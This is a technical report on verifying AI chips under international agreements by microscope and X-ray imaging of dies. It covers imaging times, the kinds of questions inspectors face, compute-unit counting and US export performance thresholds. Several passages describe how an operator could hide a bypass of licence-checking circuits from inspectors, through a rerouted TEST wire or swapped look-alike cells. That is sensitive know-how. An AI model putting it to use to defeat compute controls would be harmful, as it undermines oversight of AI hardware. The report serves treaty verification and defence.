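# Partial Imaging and Full Circuit Extraction in Treaty Inspection of AI Chips

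## What inspectors would examine in a sampled chip

Partial imaging means examining selected parts of a computer chip under a microscope to answer a particular question, such as whether the chip contains a certain circuit. Full extraction means recovering the entire circuit from images of every layer. Both techniques come from the semiconductor industry, where companies take chips apart to find manufacturing faults, copies of their designs and malicious changes. Proposals for international agreements on AI have suggested also using them to inspect AI chips. Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips that only a few factories can make, so an agreement could set rules for what those chips contain, and governments that distrust one another would want to check.

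In the basic case, a factory declares a production run of one design. An inspector picks a few chips at random, takes them to a laboratory and has to determine whether they are what the operator declared. (The operator is the party under inspection: the factory, the company that designed the chip or the state behind them.) The inspector learns little from the outside of the package. Electrical tests help more, but a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal can pass them, so the remaining option is to open the chip. Botero, Wilson and colleagues, in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (2020), rate confidence in electrical tests as quite low, because testers struggle to find the inputs that would trigger a small, well-placed circuit among billions of transistors.

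### The anatomy of a die

A die is a single piece of silicon that carries a circuit. A packaged AI chip usually holds one or more logic dies, which do the computing, and stacks of memory dies beside them. The logic die of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, measures about 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors.

The transistors, tiny electrical switches, sit at the surface of the silicon. Small metal plugs called contacts connect them to the first layer of wiring. A dozen or more metal layers sit above that, each a flat pattern of wires in insulating material. Vertical plugs called vias join one layer to the next. The lowest metal layers have the finest wires and link neighbouring transistors. The upper ones are thicker, carry signals across the die and deliver power, although some of the newest processes move the power wiring to the back of the silicon.

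Designers usually work from a library of standard cells, small ready-made layouts for one logic function each, rather than drawing transistors one at a time. Software places these cells in rows, up to billions of times on a die. Memory arrays repeat one storage cell in a dense, regular grid, and show up as plain rectangles even in a coarse picture. Cells and arrays together form blocks, the parts of a die that have one job each, such as a compute unit, a memory controller or a security processor. An overview image, which takes in the whole die but is too coarse for single transistors, will show the large blocks and how often they repeat, but not how the components are connected.

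The factory prints these layers with light. Each layer has one or more masks, which are plates that carry its pattern, and a lithography machine projects the pattern onto the silicon wafer once for each die or small group of dies. The full set of masks fixes the layout before production starts. Dies made from the same masks therefore have the same shapes, apart from random defects, so a few samples can be evidence about a whole run. An operator who wants some chips to differ has to make at least one different mask and use it on some of the wafers. Changing one metal mask is enough to reroute wires without moving any transistors. The pattern from the substitute mask has to line up with the layers above and below it; factories routinely measure and correct misalignment between layers, as imec's *Linking metrology needs to the evolving logic technology roadmap* describes.

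A chip's masks do not fully determine what it does, because after fabrication the manufacturer can blow fuses that switch parts of it off, and the owner can load new firmware. According to Botero and colleagues, a laboratory can read fuses with an electron microscope, but flash memory is difficult to read without disturbing its contents because it stores them as electric charge.

### Declared layout and netlist

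The files that inspectors would want already exist, because the factory cannot make the chip without them. *ASSURE* (2020), a paper on protecting designs from untrusted factories, outlines the usual sequence. Designers write a description of what the chip should do, and software turns this into a netlist, which lists all the circuit elements and their connections. Other software then places the elements on the die and draws the wires, and the design company sends the resulting layout files to the factory. The declared layout is the design file that the operator says the factory used to make the chip. It gives every shape on every layer.

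A circuit of three gates is enough to show the difference. Suppose a chip should run only when it has a request to run and nobody has locked it. Its netlist might read:

| Gate | Type | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | NOT | LOCKED | N1 |
| G2 | OR | N1, TEST | N2 |
| G3 | AND | N2, REQUEST | RUN |

The layout of the same circuit is a long list of rectangles and other polygons, each with a layer and coordinates. A polygon might be a strip of metal or a via, but none is labelled as a gate. To recover the table from these shapes, an analyst has to recognise three standard cells and follow every wire between them.

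Suppose the declared layout connects TEST permanently to ground, which holds it at 0. The chip then runs only when it is unlocked. If the factory instead connects that wire to an outside pin, anyone who holds the pin at 1 can run the chip even when it is locked. Both versions have the same three gates and the same transistors, and differ only in the route of one wire.

A netlist recovered from images also lacks signal names. Botero and colleagues point out that it lacks the design's hierarchy and the purpose of its blocks too, so no label identifies which of a few billion wires is TEST. Layout comparison avoids much of this work by checking images against the declared layout without recovering a netlist. Their survey includes an example from a smart card chip, where a changed or added cell is visible when the designer's layout is placed beside a microscope image of the same area. The method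 depends on a reference that the inspector can trust. In a treaty inspection, the operator supplies the reference, so a match shows that the die is the declared one but not whether the declared design is acceptable.

### Opening and imaging a die

The laboratory first removes the package mechanically and with acid, commonly fuming nitric acid. It cuts one die vertically with a diamond saw and polishes the edge to count the layers and measure their thickness. It then mounts another die flat and removes one layer at a time by chemical etching, polishing or, where it needs more precision, a focused ion beam. After each step, a scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the exposed surface, and a detector records the response point by point to form an image. Operators keep the voltage low, typically at or below five kilovolts, so that the layer underneath does not show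 through. Laboratories can also grind away the bulk silicon from the back to reach the transistors without going through the metal.

Each of these steps destroys what it removes, and an uneven polish can expose two layers at once and spoil both. Botero and colleagues relay a recommendation to have at least one die per layer, which means a dozen or more for a modern chip. They report that preparing four layers of a 130-nanometre die, a generation introduced around 2001, took a little over eight hours, although the die's area was barely more than half a square millimetre. Imaging a single layer of a 130-nanometre chip at high quality took more than 30 days. Newer microscopes with many beams are much faster, but they are scarce and expensive, and the features on current chips are far smaller. Full extraction of a leading-edge die is slow at best and may not be feasible. A laboratory interested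 in only one aspect of a chip limits its work to a bounded area called a region of interest.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a thread on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, discusses how anyone could check an inspector's finding once the chip has been destroyed, and whether the inspector could stop halfway and keep the remains as evidence. If the change is in the masks, a simpler solution is for a second laboratory to open another die made from the same masks and look in the same place. A change to only a few chips is harder to demonstrate, because the next die may well not have it.

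### Who has proposed checking sampled chips

Many plans for verifying AI agreements treat chips as items to count and locate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, includes checks on the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. Such checks could expose chips that disappear into a secret data centre, but they would not detect an altered circuit in a chip that stayed in its rack.

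A few proposals would also have inspectors check the chip's contents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states could use methods from nuclear inspections to verify each other's accounts of AI chips. To confirm that few chips at declared sites lack the required design features, inspectors would pick a random sample by serial identifier, at data centres and storage sites and soon after production, and check those chips for tampering. Baker presents the scheme as a demonstration that historical methods could work, "not a policy suggestion", and does not explain how an inspector would recognise a missing feature inside a chip. Baker does say that states would first have to develop private, secure and affordable methods for checking hardware.

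Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors visit factories, where they could check a sample of chips for the agreed mechanisms, "potentially midway through production". On a half-finished wafer, the lower layers are still near the surface, so a laboratory would have less material to strip away. But the factory has yet to add the upper wiring and could still change connections there.

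Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if an agreement relies on mechanisms built into chips, inspectors may need to evaluate the designs for backdoors and then confirm that "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" implement what the designers intended. They think many such tests may be necessary during development. They suggest using a small group of experts from each country, under strong information security, because the inspectors would see sensitive design data.

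The most specific plan is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), secure processors that would sit with AI chips inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and enforce agreed rules or report on compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes continuous oversight of the factories, independent electrical testing of every such processor, and closer study of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. Testers would feed the sampled devices unusual inputs, trigger their self-disablement mechanism, and image the chip "in great detail to check that it matches the expected design". Because thorough imaging is expensive, only a random subset of the sample might be imaged this way. The report also calls for a detailed international review of the design, which would cover weaknesses that the designers included on purpose and that layout comparison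 cannot detect.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip factories, but it leaves the methods to a later annex. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function and capabilities are difficult to discern from its outward characteristics. They expect that inspectors could still identify current AI chips by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication.

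In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) considered attacks at every stage from design to manufacture and found that no single countermeasure protects well enough. They argue for several layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for the most critical chips, and see a role for neutral third parties as verifiers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of sites as deployable now. It also describes an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, who place destructive testing of hardware samples in the top level of four and consider the highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. That judgement covers a set of measures, including continuous monitoring for deception, so it is weak evidence about destructive testing alone.

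### The questions such agreements raise

Read together, the proposals would put at least seven questions to an inspector with a die on the bench.

- How powerful is the chip? Scher and colleagues count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and require monitoring of any cluster above 16 of them.
- How much memory can it use? The same clause sets a limit of 1,280 gigabytes for a cluster, the memory of 16 H100s.
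- Which manufacturing process produced it? The draft treaty's "advanced computer chips" begin at the 28-nanometre process node, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology.
- Is a required circuit there? *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks, repeated many times over a chip, that check cryptographic licences in order to prevent unauthorised use. Standard circuit components suffice to build them, so they might be hard to tell from the logic around them.
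- Does the die match the declared layout?
- Is there anything else on it, such as a hidden function or a second way out for data? The draft treaty would allow limits on the bandwidth between chips, and an undeclared link could defeat such a limit.
- Can anyone bypass the monitoring circuit, as with the TEST wire above?

An overview image may provide much of what the first of these requires. Showing that something is nowhere on the chip takes far more imaging than finding one thing that is there.

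The proposals rarely specify how much of a chip inspectors must image. Scher and Thiergart refer to a small number of chips and Baker to a random sample, but neither gives an area or a number of layers. The flexHEG report has the most calculations, but they concern whole devices rather than parts of a chip. If an operator slips *n* altered devices into production and inspectors sample a share *p* of all devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 altered devices and a sample of one in 1,000, this is 63 percent. If the laboratory then images only one in ten of the sampled devices, the chance that an altered one is imaged drops to about 10 percent. Even then, inspectors will find the alteration only if it lies in a region and on a layer they chose to image.

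## Which kind of question needs how much of the chip

The number of regions and layers an inspector has to image depends on what they need to establish under the agreement. Treaty questions fall into four kinds: existence, quantity, conformity, and absence or behaviour. They differ mainly in how much evidence the inspector needs to answer yes and how much to answer no.

### Four kinds of question

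An existence question is whether the die contains a particular component, such as a security block that the agreement requires. An image of the block proves that it is there if the image is detailed enough to rule out a dummy. To prove that the block is missing, the inspector would have to search everywhere it could fit. In practice, the operator wants the inspector to find the block and can show where it is.

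A minimum quantity is easy to confirm, since an inspector checking for "at least 100 compute units" only has to see 100 of them. Treaty limits are mostly maximums, however. To confirm "at most 100", the inspector has to look everywhere another unit could be, because a single extra one would refute the claim.

A conformity question is whether the die matches the declared layout. A single real mismatch shows that it does not, but some apparent mismatches are false alarms. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared microscope images of four chips with their design files, and debris or dust caused false alarms at 161 of about 3.4 million cells. Opening a second die would expose such errors, because dust is unlikely to land in the same place twice.

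Proving conformity requires comparing every shape on every layer, and chips that look the same on one layer can still work differently. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images, which show the lowest layer from behind. In each of the four chips' cell libraries, they found standard cells with opposite functions that look identical or nearly identical. In one such pair, one cell holds a wire permanently at 0 and the other holds it permanently at 1. Swapping them in the three-gate circuit described earlier, where a grounded TEST wire keeps the lock effective, would let the chip run while locked. They also designed a working backdoor for a small processor using such swaps. They limit the finding to the images they had. Methods that reveal doping, the impurities that set a transistor's electrical type, might distinguish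 some of the pairs, but they expect these methods to be costly over a whole die.

The last kind of question is about absence or behaviour, such as whether data has no second way out or whether the chip can never run without a licence. One counterexample refutes either claim. Proving absence takes an exhaustive search with images fine enough to show the smallest version of the forbidden feature. Proving behaviour is harder still, because the claim must hold for every input and internal state, and no single shape on the die corresponds to it. To prove such a claim, an analyst has to recover the netlist of the relevant logic, work out what it can do, and find out how the fuses and firmware are set.

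### The burden of proof for negative claims

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this asymmetry for agreements between states. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks the capability, it may have to supply a great deal of evidence of different kinds. Likewise, it can give a credible account of one research team's work but have no good way to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. Harack and colleagues mention proof by exhaustion, a technique from logic that checks every possible case, as a model for verifying negative claims.

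A die is easier to inspect completely than a state because it is a bounded object. A laboratory could in principle image all of it, so the main obstacle is cost. Harack and colleagues name three practices that reduce the burden of inspection, which apply to chips with varying success.

Inspectors usually start from declarations, which contain a limited number of concrete claims. For a die, the declared layout replaces the general claim that nothing is hidden with a long list of shapes, each of which an inspector can check against an image. Software can then do part of the search for hidden functions by going through every polygon in the design file. But the file is evidence only about the parts of the die that the laboratory has compared with it.

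Inspectors also run parallel checks to catch omissions and inconsistencies in the operator's declaration, and the prospect of these checks may deter cheating. For a chip, they could simulate the declared netlist and compare the results with a working sample's outputs, or have another laboratory open a second die.

The third practice relies on finite quantities. If a country's total computing power is known, then the more of it inspectors can account for, the less remains for hidden uses. Harack and colleagues add that secret chip production would make such accounts misleading. On a die, the corresponding quantity is area, but accounting for area protects well only against large additions. An H100 averages about 98 million transistors per square millimetre. If an inspector accounts for 99.99 percent of its area, the remaining 0.08 square millimetres can still hold some eight million transistors.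 According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each of the licence-checking blocks proposed for AI chips would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so about 200 of them would fit in that space. Replacing one cell with another of the same size takes no extra area.

For data leaving the chip, it is better to count external connections. Every wired link has to end at a contact on the surface of the die, and these contacts are large. The count would miss a radio transmitter or a signal hidden in the traffic of a permitted link.

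The burden also depends on the standard of proof. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends that governance hardware aim for reliable evidence of tampering, comparable to what the International Atomic Energy Agency seeks, rather than absolute tamper resistance. A similar standard for imaging would accept a good chance of detecting a violation rather than require certainty that there is none.

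### Three tests for how much to image

Before choosing a microscope, an inspector can test a question in three ways.

- Does the answer depend on a bounded area? If so, the laboratory can ignore the rest of the die. The boundary should follow from physics or from an overview image, since an operator with something to hide could draw it in the wrong place.
- Is the property uniform across the die? The factory makes the whole die with one manufacturing process, for example, so a single cross-section is evidence about all of it. The layout has no such uniformity, and a thousand correct cells do not guarantee the next one.
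- How small is the smallest thing that would make the answer false? The images need at least a few pixels across it. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels, and with it the imaging time.

If the relevant area of the chip can't be bounded and the property being checked is not uniform, the inspector needs to image the whole die at a resolution fine enough to detect the smallest possible violation.

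Checking whether a chip contains more blocks of memory than the operator declared requires an image of the whole die, because an extra block could be anywhere, but the image can be coarse. Hidden memory could hold malicious software, and scanning every possible address electronically to find it is impractical. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang argues on the blog bunniestudios that an infrared photograph is enough, because even the smallest memory blocks are huge compared with the detail in the picture. The photograph reveals only regular memory arrays. A few hundred bits of storage built from ordinary logic cells would blend into their surroundings.

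An inspector cannot confirm that the chip refuses to run without a licence just by finding the licence-checking block, although this sounds like an existence question. At the H100's average density, a block of 40,000 transistors is a square about 20 micrometres wide. A microscope recording 10 million pixels a second could image one layer of it, at 5-nanometre pixels, in under two seconds. But the block does its job only if nothing bypasses it, and a bypass could start at a distant pin and be as small as one wire or one swapped cell.

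How much of the chip an inspector needs to image also depends on the chip's design. If 10,000 blocks each control a separate part of the chip, a fault in one block frees only a ten-thousandth of the computing power, which an agreement could tolerate. The inspector could then look for faults that affect many blocks, which are easier to find in a sample. This no longer works if a single test signal can override all 10,000 blocks, because that signal could free the whole chip.

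### Four levels of analysis

An overview image takes the least work. *Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (2017), which estimates chip area from photographs of dies, treats marking out the functional blocks as relatively easy compared with recovering a netlist. Companies already do this commercially for AI chips. For example, TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) covers a die from a successor to the H100. For an earlier Nvidia graphics chip, TechInsights stripped the die down to the transistor gates, photographed it through an optical microscope, identified the major blocks and listed their sizes. It also took electron microscope images of small areas to measure the standard cells and finest wires.

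Infrared light gives a similar view without opening the die. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) relies on silicon becoming transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still detect weakly. Huang removed the infrared filter from a camera and shone infrared light through the back of a chip, and the light reflected off the lowest metal layers. Each pixel covered about 1.67 micrometres on a touchscreen controller 3.9 millimetres wide, and about 1.1 micrometres in the best images, which is close to the resolution limit for that light.

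A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so single gates do not show up. Major blocks are visible, and Huang expects that even on chips below 10 nanometres an inspector could determine the size of a memory array to within a few rows or columns. At first Huang had to focus every picture by hand, but bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* reports that the system is now automated. Hackster's *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips* says it images a whole chip in minutes.

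Infrared imaging through the back of the silicon leaves the chip intact, so inspectors could photograph far more chips than if they had to destroy each one. The back must be exposed, as it is in many packages that mount the die face down. Power wiring on the back would be a problem because metal blocks infrared light.

X-rays penetrate metal as well as silicon. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) moved a chip through a narrow beam of intense X-rays at the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator, and recorded how the X-rays scattered at overlapping points. Software then computed a three-dimensional image. They first scanned an area 300 micrometres square at a resolution of 500 nanometres, which took 30 hours. They then chose a region 40 micrometres across within that area and imaged it at 19 nanometres, which took another 60 hours. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging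 for planar samples with zooming* explains that the chip went in whole and needed no further preparation for the closer scan.

This method works well for zooming into part of a chip but poorly for surveying a large one. The instrument accepts chips up to 1.2 centimetres on a side, so a laboratory would have to cut an 814-square-millimetre die into at least six pieces. At the pace of the first experiment, the coarse scan of the die alone would take about 31 years. Holler and colleagues projected that better X-ray sources and optics would allow a scan of one square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours. At that rate, the die would still take up to 2.8 years.

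The finest X-ray images cover much less. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes an image with 4-nanometre resolution of a piece less than 5 micrometres wide, which the researchers cut from a commercial chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, and Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade of the light source could in theory reduce this to one hour. The upgrade has since taken place, and Holler's *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (2026) describes new optics for the beamline.

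Smaller, laboratory X-ray instruments are less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) cites designs that resolve 100 to 150 nanometres on chips, and says that work at the highest resolution still relies on electron microscopes that destroy the region they image. X-rays are therefore most useful to treaty inspectors at the next level, regional imaging. They show all the layers of a small region at once and leave it intact for another party to examine.

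Regional imaging with an electron microscope usually takes two passes. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of automated hardware inspection, recommends first scanning a large area at just enough resolution to locate the targets, then taking high-resolution images centred on them. This method suits existence questions and questions about properties that are uniform across the die. For a question about connections, the laboratory has to repeat the high-resolution imaging on each layer that the wires pass through.

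The third level is one whole layer. At this level, Puschner and colleagues ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and imaged its lowest layer. They found 37 of the 40 altered cells they were looking for. Such an image can reveal an added cell anywhere on the die, but not a wire rerouted in a higher layer.

At the fourth level, the laboratory images all the layers. Only this level can yield a complete netlist, which many questions about behaviour require.

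### Imaging time for a large AI die

A die of 814 square millimetres, the size of the H100's, has about 33 trillion pixels per layer if each pixel is 5 nanometres wide, which puts only three pixels across a 15-nanometre wire. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would need about 38 days to image the layer, or nine hours for one percent of it. With 100-nanometre pixels, it could image the whole layer in a little over two hours. An inspector could therefore combine a coarse scan of the whole layer with a fine scan of one percent in less than half a day.

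Ten million pixels a second is a round figure, and some published rates are much higher and others much lower. Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to image 0.96 square millimetres of their 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, imaging one layer of the large die would take three and a half years. At the rates for their other three chips, it would take between one and five years. Part of the difference may come from slower scanning, which gives cleaner images.

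The fastest imaging rates come from microscopes with many beams. *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) reports imaging part of a graphics chip with 5-nanometre pixels, recording 1.7 billion pixels in 0.6 seconds. ZEISS gives a data rate of 3,000 gigabytes an hour for its 91-beam microscope. The table assumes one byte per pixel for that model.

| Imaging rate | One layer of 814 mm² | One percent of it |
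|---|---|---|
| 10 million pixels a second, 100 nm pixels | 2.3 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 million pixels a second, 5 nm pixels | 38 days | 9 hours |
| Puschner and colleagues, 28 nm chip | 3.5 years | 13 days |
| ZEISS, 91 beams, 5 nm pixels | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| Nickell and Zeidler, 331 beams, 5 nm pixels | 3.2 hours | 2 minutes |

The last row leaves out the time it takes to move the sample. The microscope would have to cover about 19,000 fields, so one extra second for each would add more than five hours. Software then has to join the images without misplacing a wire at the seams. *CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that use reverse engineering, mentions up to 1,000 images per layer for the chips it considers.

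Suppose the laboratory needs 15 images of the full die to cover all layers. At 10 million pixels a second, scanning them with 5-nanometre pixels takes about a year and a half. The upper layers have thicker wires, and if 20-nanometre pixels are enough for ten of the images, the total falls to about seven months. With 331 beams, the full set at 5 nanometres takes two days of exposure and produces about 490 terabytes of data. The slow part would then be stripping each layer evenly across more than eight square centimetres, aligning the images, and turning them into a netlist.

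## Counting compute units and measuring the memory interface

An AI chip gets most of its speed from many copies of one compute unit, and most of its memory bandwidth from a few wide connections at the edge of the die. Both are large enough to appear in an overview image, so an inspector can count the units and measure the connections without tracing wires. The image shows how much hardware the factory built, but how much of it works, and how fast, depends partly on settings the maker chooses after fabrication.

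### Counting the tiles

The laboratory starts with an overview image, which takes minutes in infrared light or a few hours in an electron microscope. The inspector looks for tiles, which are areas that share the same internal pattern. Memory arrays are the best guide, because every tile has its registers and cache in the same arrangement. Software can use one tile as a template and search the rest of the image for matches, including rotated and mirrored ones.

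Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example because the company has published the number of compute units. According to Nvidia's white paper on the chip, the full die has eight clusters of nine pairs of compute units, or 144 units in total. If these units fill half of the 814-square-millimetre die, each one covers about 2.8 square millimetres and is about 1.7 millimetres wide. An infrared camera with pixels of one to two micrometres would put about a thousand pixels across each unit.

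An inspector who mistook each pair for a single unit would count 72, half the true number, so it is worth looking at one tile more closely before trusting the total. The copies may also differ slightly. In the H100 products that the white paper describes, only two of the pairs can process graphics, so searching for exact matches to a template might miss some tiles.

Counting compute units on part of the die gives only a lower bound on the total. If the inspector images a quarter of the die and finds 36 units, the die has at least 36. Multiplying by four assumes that each of the other three quarters holds the same number, but the operator may have packed more units into them.

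Even a count over the whole die finds only units that resemble the template, so it would miss any compute units an operator added with a different layout. To allow for this, the inspector can mark every area that matches no known block and estimate how many compute units would fit there. With tiles of 2.8 square millimetres, an unidentified area of 28 square millimetres could hold ten more, raising the upper bound from 144 units to 154. Units without their own cache would be smaller, so a cautious inspector would base the estimate on the area of the multipliers alone. Closer images of the unidentified areas would then lower the bound.

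If the package holds several logic dies, the inspector has to repeat the count on each of them.

### Estimating the multipliers in one tile

Most of the work in training or running an AI model is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. Each compute unit on the H100 has four tensor cores, which are blocks built to do multiply-accumulates.

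The number of multipliers in a tensor core can be calculated from the chip's published speed. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the large-server version (SXM). That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate by skipping some zeros in the data. Without it, the rate is about 989 trillion. Lockwood's notes on the chip list a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz for this kind of work. Dividing 989 trillion by 1.83 billion cycles a second and by the 528 tensor cores in use gives 1,024 operations per core in each cycle, or 512 multiply-accumulates. An inspector should therefore expect about 512 16-bit multipliers in each tensor core and 2,048 in each compute unit, if each multiplier produces one result per cycle.

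To check this, the laboratory images one tile in enough detail to show its standard cells. At 5-nanometre pixels and 10 million pixels a second, a tile of 2.8 square millimetres takes about three hours per layer. Multipliers are recognisable as grids of small adders. The size of the grid grows with the square of the number of digits, so it is a clue to the length of the numbers that the chip can multiply. The common 16-bit floating-point format has 11 significant binary digits, so its multiplier has to combine 121 one-bit products. The more precise of the H100's two 8-bit formats has four significant binary digits, so its multiplier has to combine 16.

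The estimate can still be wrong by a factor of two or more. Layout software may scatter the cells of one multiplier among those of its neighbours. A wide multiplier may be able to split into several narrow ones, and a slow one may accept new inputs only every second cycle. An analyst would need the tile's netlist to settle these points. Imaging works better as a check on a declared figure. If the operator declares 512 multipliers per core and the image shows room for a thousand, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. The result applies to the other tiles only if they have the same internal circuitry, and matching memory arrays are good but incomplete evidence of that.

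### The performance score in US export rules

The best-developed legal limits on chip performance are in US export controls, which use a score called total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US agency that administers these controls:

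TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The score adds up all processing units in the chip and leaves out any gain from sparsity. If the chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest resulting score counts. A chip reaches 4,800, for instance, with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. (The factor of 2 is already in these rates, since makers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations.)

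In terms of what an inspector can count, the formula becomes:

TPP = 2 × compute units × multipliers per unit × clock speed × bit length ÷ 10<sup>12</sup>

Performance density is the TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres. The area includes every logic die made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all leading-edge chips. Density matters because a maker could otherwise get under a TPP limit by splitting a large chip into small ones. If Nvidia divided the 132 working units of an H100 among four dies of a quarter the size, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below a limit of 4,800, but the same density as the H100.

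The main thresholds are these:

| Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Upper class of controlled chips |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Upper class |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower class |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower class |
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau, under further conditions |
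| More than 12,000,000 TPP in total | Licence for chips in data centres that supply this much computing power to certain foreign companies |

The first four rows come from the 2025 text. Below a TPP of 4,800, they apply only to chips that the maker designs or markets for data centres, and a microscope cannot show how a chip is marketed. The fifth row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The last comes from a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule concerns companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule still identifies chips by the older classification. A combined TPP of 12 million corresponds to about 758 H100s.

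### The H100's score

The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of about 15,800. The 8-bit score is the same because the rate doubles as the number of bits halves. Dividing the score by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. Nvidia also sells the chip in two slower versions, the NVL and the PCIe. The table uses Nvidia's published rates without sparsity and derives the clock speeds from them. The last row assumes that all 144 units run at the SXM version's clock speed.

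| Version | Units enabled | Implied clock | 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 114 | 1.62 GHz | 757 trillion | 12,100 | 14.9 |
| NVL | 132 | 1.55 GHz | 836 trillion | 13,400 | 16.4 |
| SXM | 132 | 1.83 GHz | 989 trillion | 15,800 | 19.4 |
| Every unit on | 144 | 1.83 GHz | 1,079 trillion | 17,300 | 21.2 |

All four rows are far above 4,800 and 5.92, so an inspector could place the chip in the upper class without knowing which version it is. At the SXM clock speed, each unit contributes about 120 points, and 41 units are enough to pass 4,800, so a partial count is sufficient here. The exact number of working units matters much more when a chip is close to a limit.

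The density rule makes little difference for a die this large. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 has a density of at least 5.92 only if its area is below about 811 square millimetres. The rule is much stricter for smaller dies. A die of 300 square millimetres reaches the upper class at a TPP of 1,776. Its maker could lower the density by adding empty silicon, since the definition counts all of the die's area, including unused space that an overview image would show.

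None of these images show clock speed, which depends on settings, voltage and cooling. A photograph of the die would not reveal that the SXM version scores 18 percent more than the NVL, because both have 132 working units. The maker's figure can also change while the design stays the same. Nvidia's white paper gave a preliminary rate of 800 trillion operations a second for the PCIe version, but the final rate is about 757 trillion.

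An inspector could measure the clock speed of a working chip, but the operator might raise it later. A treaty could instead fix a reference clock speed for the calculation. The reference needs to be higher than any speed the chips could sustain, or the result would not be a maximum. At a reference of 2 gigahertz, 144 units with 2,048 multipliers each would score about 18,900.

### Units that exist but are switched off

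Chip makers include spare units because large dies rarely come out perfect. If each of 144 units independently had a 3 percent chance of a defect, only about 1.2 percent of dies would have 144 good units, but more than 99.9 percent would have at least 132. The maker can use nearly all of its output by selling the chip with 132 units. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, an article by the computing rental company Spheron, says that dies unable to run 132 units reliably can still be sold as the PCIe version with 114.

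In this example, the average die has four or five defective units, but the maker switches off twelve so that all the chips perform alike. Most of the disabled units would therefore work. This spare capacity matters for an arms-control-style agreement if someone could turn it on.

After testing a die, the maker usually sets fuses on it to record which units are off. In one common type, a strong current makes a narrow conducting link fail. In another, called an antifuse, a high voltage punctures a thin insulating film so that it begins to conduct. When the chip starts, its control circuits or firmware read the fuses and send work only to the units that are on. Firmware can also hold this setting without fuses, in which case an update could reverse it.

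A disabled unit has the same transistors and wires as a working one, because the same masks produced both. A picture of the tiles shows 144 units on every version of the H100. To find out how many are enabled, the inspector has to test a working chip or read its fuses.

One electrical test counts compute units by timing. The tester writes a small program that fully occupies one unit for a set time, such as one second, and starts many copies at once. On an H100 with 132 enabled units, 132 copies finish together after one second. With 133, one copy has to wait for a free unit, so the batch takes two seconds. The tester finds the number of units in use from where this jump occurs, without relying on the number the chip's software reports. A second program that multiplies large matrices can measure the chip's actual speed, which will normally be somewhat below the theoretical peak used to calculate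 the TPP.

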